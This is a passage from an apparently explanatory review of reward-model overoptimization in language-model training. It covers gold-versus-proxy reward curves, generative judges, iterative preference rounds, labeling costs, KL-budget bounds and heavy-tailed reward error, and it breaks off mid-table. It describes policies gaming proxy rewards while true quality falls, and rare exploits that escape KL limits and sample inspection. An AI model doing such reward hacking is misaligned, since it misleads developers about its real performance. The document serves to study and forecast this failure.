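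Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL divergence, using win rates in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. They note that a quadratic in d fit about as well. Gao and colleagues used that quadratic for best-of-n, apart from a possible constant term. So these data support d as the horizontal axis but do not show which of the two formulas is better.

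The choice of formula greatly affects the forecast. The invented run in the previous section had a gold reward of 0.30 at 1 nat and 0.65 at 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula through those two rounded points puts the peak at about 57 nats, so a developer using it would continue training. The best-of-n formula through the same points puts the peak at 14 nats, before the second measurement, so a developer using that formula would already have stopped.

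A fit made after the fact does not settle this, because both formulas have a single hump and their constants can be adjusted to match most single-humped curves. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the 2022 formula can describe a win-rate curve, but they did not use it to predict the rest of a run from its early part, or to predict the curve for a model size left out of the fit. The formula also starts at zero and has no upper limit, whereas a win rate starts at the initial model's win rate and cannot exceed 100%.

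They also checked whether any training metric could stand in for the win rate. One was accuracy, or how often each policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred answer first. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

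The researchers illustrate one reason with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start, and the data contain two comparisons, one favoring A over B and the other B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, regardless of the probability of C. A policy that answers A half the time and B half the time reaches this minimum, but so does a policy that always answers C, which appears in neither comparison. A developer who sees only the loss cannot tell these policies apart. When the researchers trained a small network on an artificial task with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

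### Reward models that write out a verdict

The reward models in the earlier experiments output a number, whereas a generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which one is better, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested these models on creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

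Their gold judge was a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. "Answer-only" judges learned by imitation to output just the verdict. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

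Each judge then supplied preferences for training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy judge compared them in both orders, and a DPO update moved the policy toward the winner. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, with an evaluation every 10 steps. The researchers converted the gold judge's comparisons into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

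The thinking judges were more accurate on held-out story pairs at every size, but in training the answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table gives the difference in peak gold Elo and the head-to-head win rate it implies between the two peak policies.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only peak minus thinking peak, in Elo (95% interval) | Implied win rate of answer-only policy |
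|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons, and each setting has only one training run, so they do not include variation between runs.

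Policies trained by thinking judges also fell further from their peaks. By the end of the run they had lost 130 Elo on average, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In a separate comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a thinking judge of the same size peaked at 803 gold Elo at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. The step-460 policy would lose to the step-320 version about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, its proxy judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so a developer watching only the proxy would have thought the policy was still improving. At step 460, a policy trained by an off-the-shelf thinking judge, with no extra training for the task, had a higher gold rating (542).

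These results undercut the easy forecast that would follow from Gao and colleagues' hypothesis about validation loss, because the judge that did better on held-out data was usually the worse one to train against. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, which might explain the mismatch, but a second experiment found a similar one between checkpoints of a single thinking judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, yet the checkpoint from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final one.

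Judge size is a partial exception. Larger answer-only judges trained better policies, and the 14-billion-parameter judge was the best of them for a 4-billion-parameter policy. But among the thinking judges, the policy trained by the 8-billion-parameter judge peaked slightly higher than the one trained by the 14-billion-parameter judge (1,507 against 1,451).

Raychev and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why held-out accuracy can mislead, but did not measure how much each contributes. First, the held-out pairs are human-written stories, while in training the judge compares the policy's own stories, which change as the policy does. Stiennon and colleagues had measured a similar drop with ROUGE, which agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between samples from their supervised models but only about 50%, which is chance, for samples from a policy trained on human feedback.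 Second, accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a wrong verdict in DPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can train very different policies. Third, Raychev and colleagues discarded pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancelled out, so different judges left different pairs to train on.

Policy size also affected when the peak came. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. In the 2022 results, by contrast, the larger policy needed more steps to reach its peak. A developer who took a stopping time from a small policy would have trained the 8-billion-parameter one far too long.

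Raychev and colleagues caution that their gold judge, itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, may share preferences with the answer-only proxies that real readers don't have. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated that policy highly. The researchers also had a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare the peak policies from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. It did so in 17 of 40 comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, where the gold ratings imply a win rate of 69%, and in 25 of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges, where they imply 82%. In both settings the implied rate lies outside the 95% interval around the second judge's result, so the two judges disagree about the size of the advantage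 and possibly about whether it exists.

This weakens the claim that answer-only judges are better. It affects the point about forecasting less, because a developer who knew only held-out accuracy could not have predicted either judge's result.

The researchers also did not fit a law relating gold reward to KL divergence. The KL values they had kept had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct, and some were negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. They did fit a regression that predicts gold Elo from the logarithms of policy and judge size, and it explains 95% of the variation. But it has six constants for 16 configurations and they did not test it on new ones, so it has not been shown to forecast gold Elo. The experiment also covers only one kind of writing and one family of models.

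### Repeated rounds of fresh data

Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that k rounds of fresh comparisons would add β d log k to the gold reward. Developers were already collecting comparisons in rounds. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model partly on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous one. Wolf and colleagues tested the practice under controlled conditions, using the open-model set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

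The researchers used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds. They varied which comparisons the reward model learned from, which reward models the policy optimized against, and where the policy started each round.

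In the first round, gold reward fell below the starting model's level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive gold reward beyond that point. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest comparisons, or a constant-size sample from all rounds, gave smaller gains. At 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from different rounds did not beat using the latest one, though combining them helped more at 160 million.

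A stopping point measured in the first round would therefore be too cautious for later rounds, and it would not carry over to another experiment. Although OpenAI's 10 nats marks the start of a decline and the 200 nats here marks a collapse, a twentyfold difference is still a strong reason to measure KL limits separately for each set-up.

The worst results came from the setup closest to the formula's assumptions, in which each round continues from where the last one stopped. There, Wolf and colleagues found that the policy overoptimized in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights gave steadier improvement, but individual seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. This doesn't refute the formula, which predicts a gain only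 if the developer stops each round early enough, because these rounds had a fixed length. But it does mean that forecast errors can compound in repeated training, since an overshoot in one round damages the starting point for the next unless the developer goes back to the original model.

Wolf and colleagues found another warning sign by comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on the same scale. In every round, the mismatch first shrank and then grew again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. They argue that this measure detects errors among the highest-scoring answers that average scores miss. However, it requires gold scores for every checkpoint, so it could refine gold-score measurements but not replace them.

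### The cost of measuring gold reward with people

A standard sample-size calculation shows how many human ratings a measured curve needs. Suppose a policy's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With p₁ and p₂ as the two win rates, each checkpoint needs

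n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Putting in the win rates gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

So the developer needs about 1,500 comparisons per checkpoint, or about 15,000 for a curve with ten checkpoints. That is nearly a quarter of the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published. Their training data took thousands of labeler hours, so a single checkpoint would take roughly 50 hours of labeling or more.

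The required number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the fall. To detect a fall from 60% to 58%, the developer needs about 9,500 comparisons per checkpoint. This is a problem near a smooth peak, where the first falls are small. With the 256 prompts per evaluation that Rafailov and colleagues used, a comparison of two checkpoints would reliably detect only falls of about 12 points or more. Their conclusion has more support than one such comparison, because similar humps appeared across many configurations and using the same prompts for every checkpoint removes some of the noise. But a developer with only one run lacks that repetition.

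Labelers could compare the two checkpoints' answers directly instead of comparing each with references. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 60% and 55% against the same references imply that the earlier checkpoint beats the later one 55.1% of the time. Detecting that difference from 50% takes about 750 comparisons in total, while detecting the difference between the two separate win rates takes about 3,060. The saving depends on Bradley-Terry holding for the two policies, and a direct comparison doesn't show whether either is better than the references.

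More reliable labels also cost more. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but tripled the cost per comparison. They usually collected one label per comparison and spent the budget on more comparisons.

Model judges reduce the cost but still take considerable computing time. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor to train all four rounds of a single run. Scoring the results with the 7-billion-parameter gold model, using 2,000 prompts every 300 steps, took another 18 hours.

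## Predicting the safe amount of optimization from the amount of preference data

Before a run starts, a developer knows how many comparisons trained the reward model. If that number determined the safe amount of optimization, the developer could skip most of the gold measurements. Gao and colleagues found that more data reduced overoptimization, but the constants in their formulas changed too irregularly with data size to give a rule. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a rule from a simple model of choosing among answers. Under their rule, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

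### The model and the bound

The model has a fixed collection of possible responses. Each response's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt admits each response as a possible answer with probability p, regardless of the response's reward.

The developer receives M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards. A prompt then arrives, and the policy uses the comparisons to pick one admitted response. The starting policy picks without any information about rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The KL budget K is the largest average divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, and the gain is the policy's average gold reward minus μ. For every policy,

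gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is therefore subject to two limits, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and the smaller one applies.

### Why the KL budget limits the gain

Let X be the chosen response's gold reward minus μ. The starting policy's choice is independent of the rewards, so X is normal with mean zero under that policy, and for any positive number t the average of e^(tX) is e^(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality connects averages under two distributions. The average of any quantity under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average, under the old distribution, of e raised to that quantity. Applied to tX, it gives

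t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, so we can choose t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so gain ≤ σ√(2K).

This limit predates its application to preference data. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a similar bound on how much analysts overstate a result when they choose what to report after seeing the data. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound for language models when rewards under the starting policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

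The bound applies even when selecting by gold reward. Choosing the best of 1,000 normal draws gains 3.24σ on average, and the bound at the corresponding 5.9 nats is 3.44σ, so it is fairly tight. For small d, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula gives a gain of about αd, so the bound also implies that α cannot exceed √2 when the gold reward is normal with a variance of one.

### Why the data limit the gain

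M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so each of the others still has an expected reward of μ. The policy therefore cannot do better on average than an imaginary chooser who knows the exact gold reward of every compared response the prompt allows and picks the best one, or an average response if all of them are below μ.

Let Z be this chooser's gain on a particular prompt. Since Z is either zero or the X of one compared response, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(tX) over the admitted compared responses. A prompt admits at most 2pM of them on average, and each contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average. So

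average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

The exponential function curves upward, so e raised to the average of tZ is at most the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

t · (average of Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the inequality from the KL argument with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The same choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Noisy labels do not raise this limit, because the proof already covers a chooser that sees the exact gold rewards.

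### What the rule gives in numbers

The two limits meet at K = log(1 + 2pM). More divergence can in principle increase the gain up to that budget, after which the data limit prevents any further increase. With σ = 1 and p = 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, moves the meeting point from 7.1 to 13.3 nats but raises the largest possible gain by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2. Each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats to the budget.

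Under best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of draws at the meeting point is proportional to M. The meeting point is at about 3,300 draws for 600 comparisons and 1.6 million for 300,000. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula for K overstates the divergence when answers repeat.

The developer does not know p in advance, and it matters as much as the amount of data:

| Share of responses admitted, p | Meeting point at M = 600 | Largest gain at M = 600 | Meeting point at M = 300,000 | Largest gain at M = 300,000 |
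|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ |
| 0.01 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 0.001 | 0.8 nats | 1.3σ | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |

Lowering p from 1 to 0.001 takes at least as much off the budget as the extra data add. But the extra data add nearly the same amount in every row, between 5.6 and 6.2 nats, so the rule is more useful for extending a budget that a developer has already measured than for setting one from scratch. For example, with the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published, the rule gives a meeting point of 11.8 nats if p = 1, close to the 10 nats at which OpenAI usually saw the true objective start to fall. But it gives 7.2 nats if p = 0.01, so the agreement at p = 1 is weak evidence for the rule.

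Aouad and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic growth is achievable, up to a constant factor. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which ranks them completely. The policy then draws up to e^K of the admitted responses and keeps the highest-ranked. Because only √(2M) responses are ranked, the gain stops growing at a budget of about log(p√(2M)), which for p = 1 is half the meeting point. With 300,000 comparisons, the construction ranks 774 responses and its gain stops growing at 6.7 nats, while the meeting point is 13.3. These budgets correspond to best-of-n with about 2,100 and 1.6 million draws, so the theory predicts the budget itself much less precisely than how it grows with data.

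### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public data set of chatbot conversations, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each, and split these into 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The main runs used noiseless labels, which always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. For the two smaller proxies, they also sampled noisy labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of those differed from the noiseless ones.

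They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-n and policy tilting. Best-of-n went up to n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats. Policy tilting, which needs no policy training, weights the responses by the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which is also DPO's starting point. Weakening the penalty optimizes harder. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold gain along the curve, then fitted these peaks with a + b·f(M), trying four choices of f.

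For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the predicted form √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain between data sizes (R² = 0.992). The R² was 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The predicted form's R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but on four prompts that the researchers examined, they were skewed toward low values.

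The results clearly rule out peaks that grow in proportion to the data or to its square root, but they only weakly distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-n), while with noiseless labels, paired tests favored the predicted √(log M) for the two larger proxies. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. Even if the peaks followed √(log M) exactly, a straight line in log M through the same ten data sizes would reach an R² of about 0.998.

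This ambiguity matters little for forecasting. Suppose a developer fits both functions to the peaks at 600 and 300,000 comparisons and extrapolates a hundredfold to 30 million. The predicted rise from 600 to 30 million comparisons is 1.59 times the measured rise with one function and 1.74 times with the other, a difference of about 10%.

### How far the experiment supports the theory

A good fit to √(log M) is weaker support for the proof than it appears, because the proof's assumptions would not produce these results. If rewards are independent, the winner of a single comparison is on average 0.56σ better than μ. When each response appears in only one pair, the data contain no other information about the winner, so no policy could gain more than 0.56σ, however many pairs the developer collected. The test responses also came from new prompts and appeared in no comparison, so strictly speaking,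 the proof's assumptions predict no gain from them.

Real proxies do better because they learn what good answers have in common and apply it to answers they have never seen. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a closely related model and acknowledge that independent rewards rule out this generalization. They partly fix the problem by sorting outcomes into clusters, each with a single reward independent of the others. If we read the preference-data model the same way, its "responses" are kinds of answer, and p is the share of kinds that suit a prompt. That makes the model more believable, but a developer would need to count the kinds of answer in a data set to estimate p.

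The experiment also suggests that p was below about 0.005 or that the real limit is well under the upper bound, which the construction with √(2M) responses allows. If p were 1 and the bound exact, data beyond about 1,500 comparisons could not have raised the peak, because best-of-8,192 reaches only 8 nats. But the gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons.

Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the data set of 600 comparisons covered two prompts and the one of 300,000 covered 1,000. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from more comparisons and how much from more varied prompts. A developer whose comparisons each come from a different prompt should expect different constants, and perhaps a different curve.

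### A ceiling does not show where the fall begins

The bound limits the best attainable gain, which never falls as the optimization budget grows, because a policy need not use its whole budget. In the model, even optimizing the proxy is safe if the proxy is ideal, meaning that it scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy chosen using only those comparisons then has the same average proxy and gold reward, so raising the average proxy reward cannot lower the average gold reward. The gain levels off, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. The theory's "safe" budget is therefore the point beyond which more optimization brings no further gain, and optimizing a flawed proxy can start to lower the gold reward much earlier.

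Unlike the preference-data model, Marklund and colleagues' model includes a fall in performance, because the two make different assumptions about unfamiliar responses. In the preference-data model, a response that nobody compared is on average as good as one from the starting policy, so moving toward such responses does no harm on average. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that the starting policy does much better than a typical outcome an optimizer could reach, which seems closer to the truth for a language model that already writes sensible text. Under that assumption, optimizing a poor proxy leaves the policy worse than when it started.

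They prove that the information a proxy needs to avoid this grows in inverse proportion to the attainability of outcomes, which is the chance that a capable agent aiming at a given outcome could bring it about. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where optimizing an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 bits of information about the true reward, divided by the attainability. At an attainability of one in a thousand, that is about 2,300 bits, which takes at least 2,300 comparisons because each supplies at most one bit. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with arbitrarily little information still beats the starting policy if optimization is weak enough. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a safe amount of optimization exists but doesn't give its size.

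Even with the amount of data held fixed, the safe amount of optimization can vary widely. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had four existing reward models score the same 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the Tulu reward model saw both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points by n = 256. The reward model and its training data were the same in both cases, so a rule based on M would have given the same budget.

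Best-of-n depends on the very top of the proxy's ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in how good the answers in the top fraction δ of their rankings are, their results at n draws differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of gold reward. A flaw in the top 0.01% of answers can shift the result by at most 1% of the range at n = 100, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000. So a curve that rises until n reaches the size of the pool may not keep rising after that. They also prove that independent normal error cannot make the curve fall when the gold reward is bounded, just as it cannot when the gold reward is normal. A fall requires another kind of error, such as heavy-tailed error, and we can't tell from the number of comparisons which kind a proxy has.

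Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead base their analysis on the reward model's average squared error and how well the starting model covers good answers. If the best answer has a one-in-1,000 probability under the starting model, and the reward model's typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, then in the worst case any selection method scores at least 0.08 lower than always giving that answer. They also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold, a decline that the bound based on M does not describe. However, measuring the squared error requires gold scores.

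The same is true of HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. They claim that the gold reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases, which would justify stopping at the first fall. Gui and colleagues' result is weaker and more plausible. It allows the curve to change direction as many times as the gold reward does when plotted against proxy rank. For example, the gold reward can fall and then recover if the proxy overrates one rare kind of answer but ranks even rarer, good answers above it.

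### Which grade of prediction this is

The √(log M) law is better justified as a forecast than a formula chosen by trial and error, because its shape comes from a proof. But Aouad and colleagues estimated a and b from the same ten data sizes they used to compute R², so the R² values don't test the law's predictions for other data sizes. They also fitted the height of the peak, while a developer deciding when to stop needs to know where the peak occurs. The support for the KL budget rule is therefore mainly theoretical.

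A developer could use the height law to forecast the gold peak at 300,000 comparisons by training small reward models on, say, 600 and 4,800 comparisons, measuring the gold peak for each, and extrapolating. The extrapolation multiplies the measured difference between the two peaks by 2.7, so if the peak at 4,800 comparisons is 0.03 too high, the forecast is 0.08 too high. The forecast might still be accurate enough to decide whether to pay for more comparisons.

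Using the budget rule this way is harder because it requires a measured peak location at one data size and the same optimization method at the next, as KL values are not comparable between methods. If best-of-n peaks at 6 nats with 10,000 comparisons, the rule gives a peak of about 8.3 nats with 100,000, assuming that the larger data set has similar prompts and that the new proxy does not make new kinds of errors on the responses it scores highest.

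## What theory says about gradual and sudden breakdown

A developer who extrapolates a gold-reward curve assumes that the early part of the curve helps predict the later part. Whether it does depends on the reward model's error X, which is an answer's proxy reward U minus its gold reward V. With some kinds of error, one early measurement determines the whole curve, but with others the curve can rise normally for a long time and then collapse.

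### Normal, independent error

Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². This is the regressional case of Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed share k = σ²/(σ² + τ²) of every proxy gain is real. To derive it, split V into kU and a remainder, V − kU. The covariance of the remainder with U is

σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0

For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every value of U. That leaves

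E[V | U = u] = k·u

Best-of-n chooses by proxy score alone, so the average gold reward is k times the average proxy reward at every n. With σ = τ = 1, the best of 10 answers has an average proxy reward of 2.18 and an average gold reward of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. A developer who measured both rewards at n = 10 could therefore forecast the gold reward at any n from the proxy alone. The gold reward is also almost proportional to d (0.92d at n = 10 and 0.94d at n = 1,000), so β in the best-of-n formula would be close to zero. A clearly positive β is evidence of a different kind of error.

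The curve keeps rising under somewhat weaker assumptions. Gao and colleagues proved that the formula still holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within a narrow band. By a standard result in statistics, the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises if the error is independent and its log-density is concave, as with uniform or exponential errors. If the error never exceeds δ in either direction, the average gold reward cannot drop by more than 2δ while the average proxy reward rises, even if the error depends on V. A large fall therefore requires some large errors. The main candidate causes are heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

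### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but no more gold reward than that model.

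To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers with an error above t to c/t, scaling all of them by the same factor. Each of these answers adds at least t to the proxy reward, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL cost is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the cost rises.

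For example, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 0.001 costs

0.001 · log(10⁹) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

This adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average proxy reward. If the policy scales up the whole tail equally, it adds about 2,000, because errors above a million average two million under this distribution. Raising the threshold to a billion and lowering the probability to one in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the proxy reward were normal, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

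The other 999 answers in every thousand come from the starting distribution, so the average gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. In their model, the developer gets almost no improvement from optimization but keeps the starting model's quality.

Samples from the starting model would not reveal this failure. A million samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of including an error above 1,000,000. The largest error would typically be around 1,000, which might make a careful developer suspect a heavy tail. But if the errors looked normal down to probabilities of one in a million and became heavy-tailed only beyond that, the samples would probably look harmless. Reading 100 of the trained policy's outputs would not help much either, since there is a 90% chance that none would contain an exploit. The developer would see the average proxy reward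 jump, but a limit on KL divergence would not stop the run.

A KL penalty works much better when the error is independent and light-tailed. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because the gold reward V and the error X are independent, this reweights them separately. The policy improves the gold reward exactly as if it were optimizing V alone, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if V has no upper limit, the average gold reward then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They assume that a best policy exists at every β. An error with an exponential tail counts as light-tailed but violates this assumption, because the average of e^(X/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough.

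The proof for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that KL divergence is more likely to grow along with reward than to shrink to zero. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do, because a policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme at the expense of ordinary answers. A bounded reward prevents unlimited gains in proxy reward, but it can misrepresent a goal whose true value is heavy-tailed. Clipping a stock-trading agent's reward, for example, removes its incentive to limit losses beyond the clipping point.

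### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and had Starling score another 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail decays. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's on Llama's text were close to normal. One outlier made Starling's scores on random text ambiguous, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

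Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, not far above ordinary text, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

This is decent evidence that the heavy-tailed failure does not threaten these two models under ordinary sampling, but it can't rule the failure out. The researchers measured the proxy reward, not its error, although a light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error. Even if a sample of 16,000 ordinary answers contains no extreme ones, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only extreme answers more common than about one in 5,300. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A tail measurement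 needs no labels and can be made before training, but it forecasts whether a KL penalty can be trusted, not where the gold reward will peak.

If the tail is normal, a developer can also use it to predict the proxy reward itself. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate the expected best score among N answers from a much smaller number m. They keep the top-scoring fraction of the m answers, find the normal distribution whose upper tail has the same mean and variance as those scores, and predict

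best of N ≈ μ + σ·E(N)

where μ and σ are the fitted mean and standard deviation and E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 1,000, E(N) is 3.24. They examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a contest math problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail was close to normal.

Li and colleagues proved a bound on the prediction error that scales with √(log N / m). Increasing N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises this bound by only about 41%, so a small pilot sample can support a long extrapolation. Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, and this method could partly fill that gap for best-of-n. But it forecasts the proxy reward, not the gold reward. Converting proxy to gold requires a relationship such as E[V | U = u] = k·u. Estimating k takes gold scores, and the relationship is wrong whenever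 the gold curve turns down. The method also assumes a light tail, so it would miss a heavy tail that starts beyond the pilot sample.

### Error that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues noticed that their findings did not fit the falling gold reward curves of Gao and colleagues, because gold reward should keep rising if a reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, since a policy optimized for high error may learn features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed error, or that a stronger search would find heavy tails in open models.

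They give an example of an error that is unbiased at every level of quality but not independent of it. The gold reward V is standard normal. Answers with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers have no error. The reward model is therefore exactly right about the best and worst answers and noisy about mediocre ones.

The table compares this case with two cases of independent error, one standard normal and one with the 1/t² tail from the earlier example. Each entry is the average gold reward of answers whose proxy reward is at or above the threshold. The average over all answers is zero.

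| Proxy threshold | Normal, independent error | Heavy-tailed, independent error | Error only on mediocre answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
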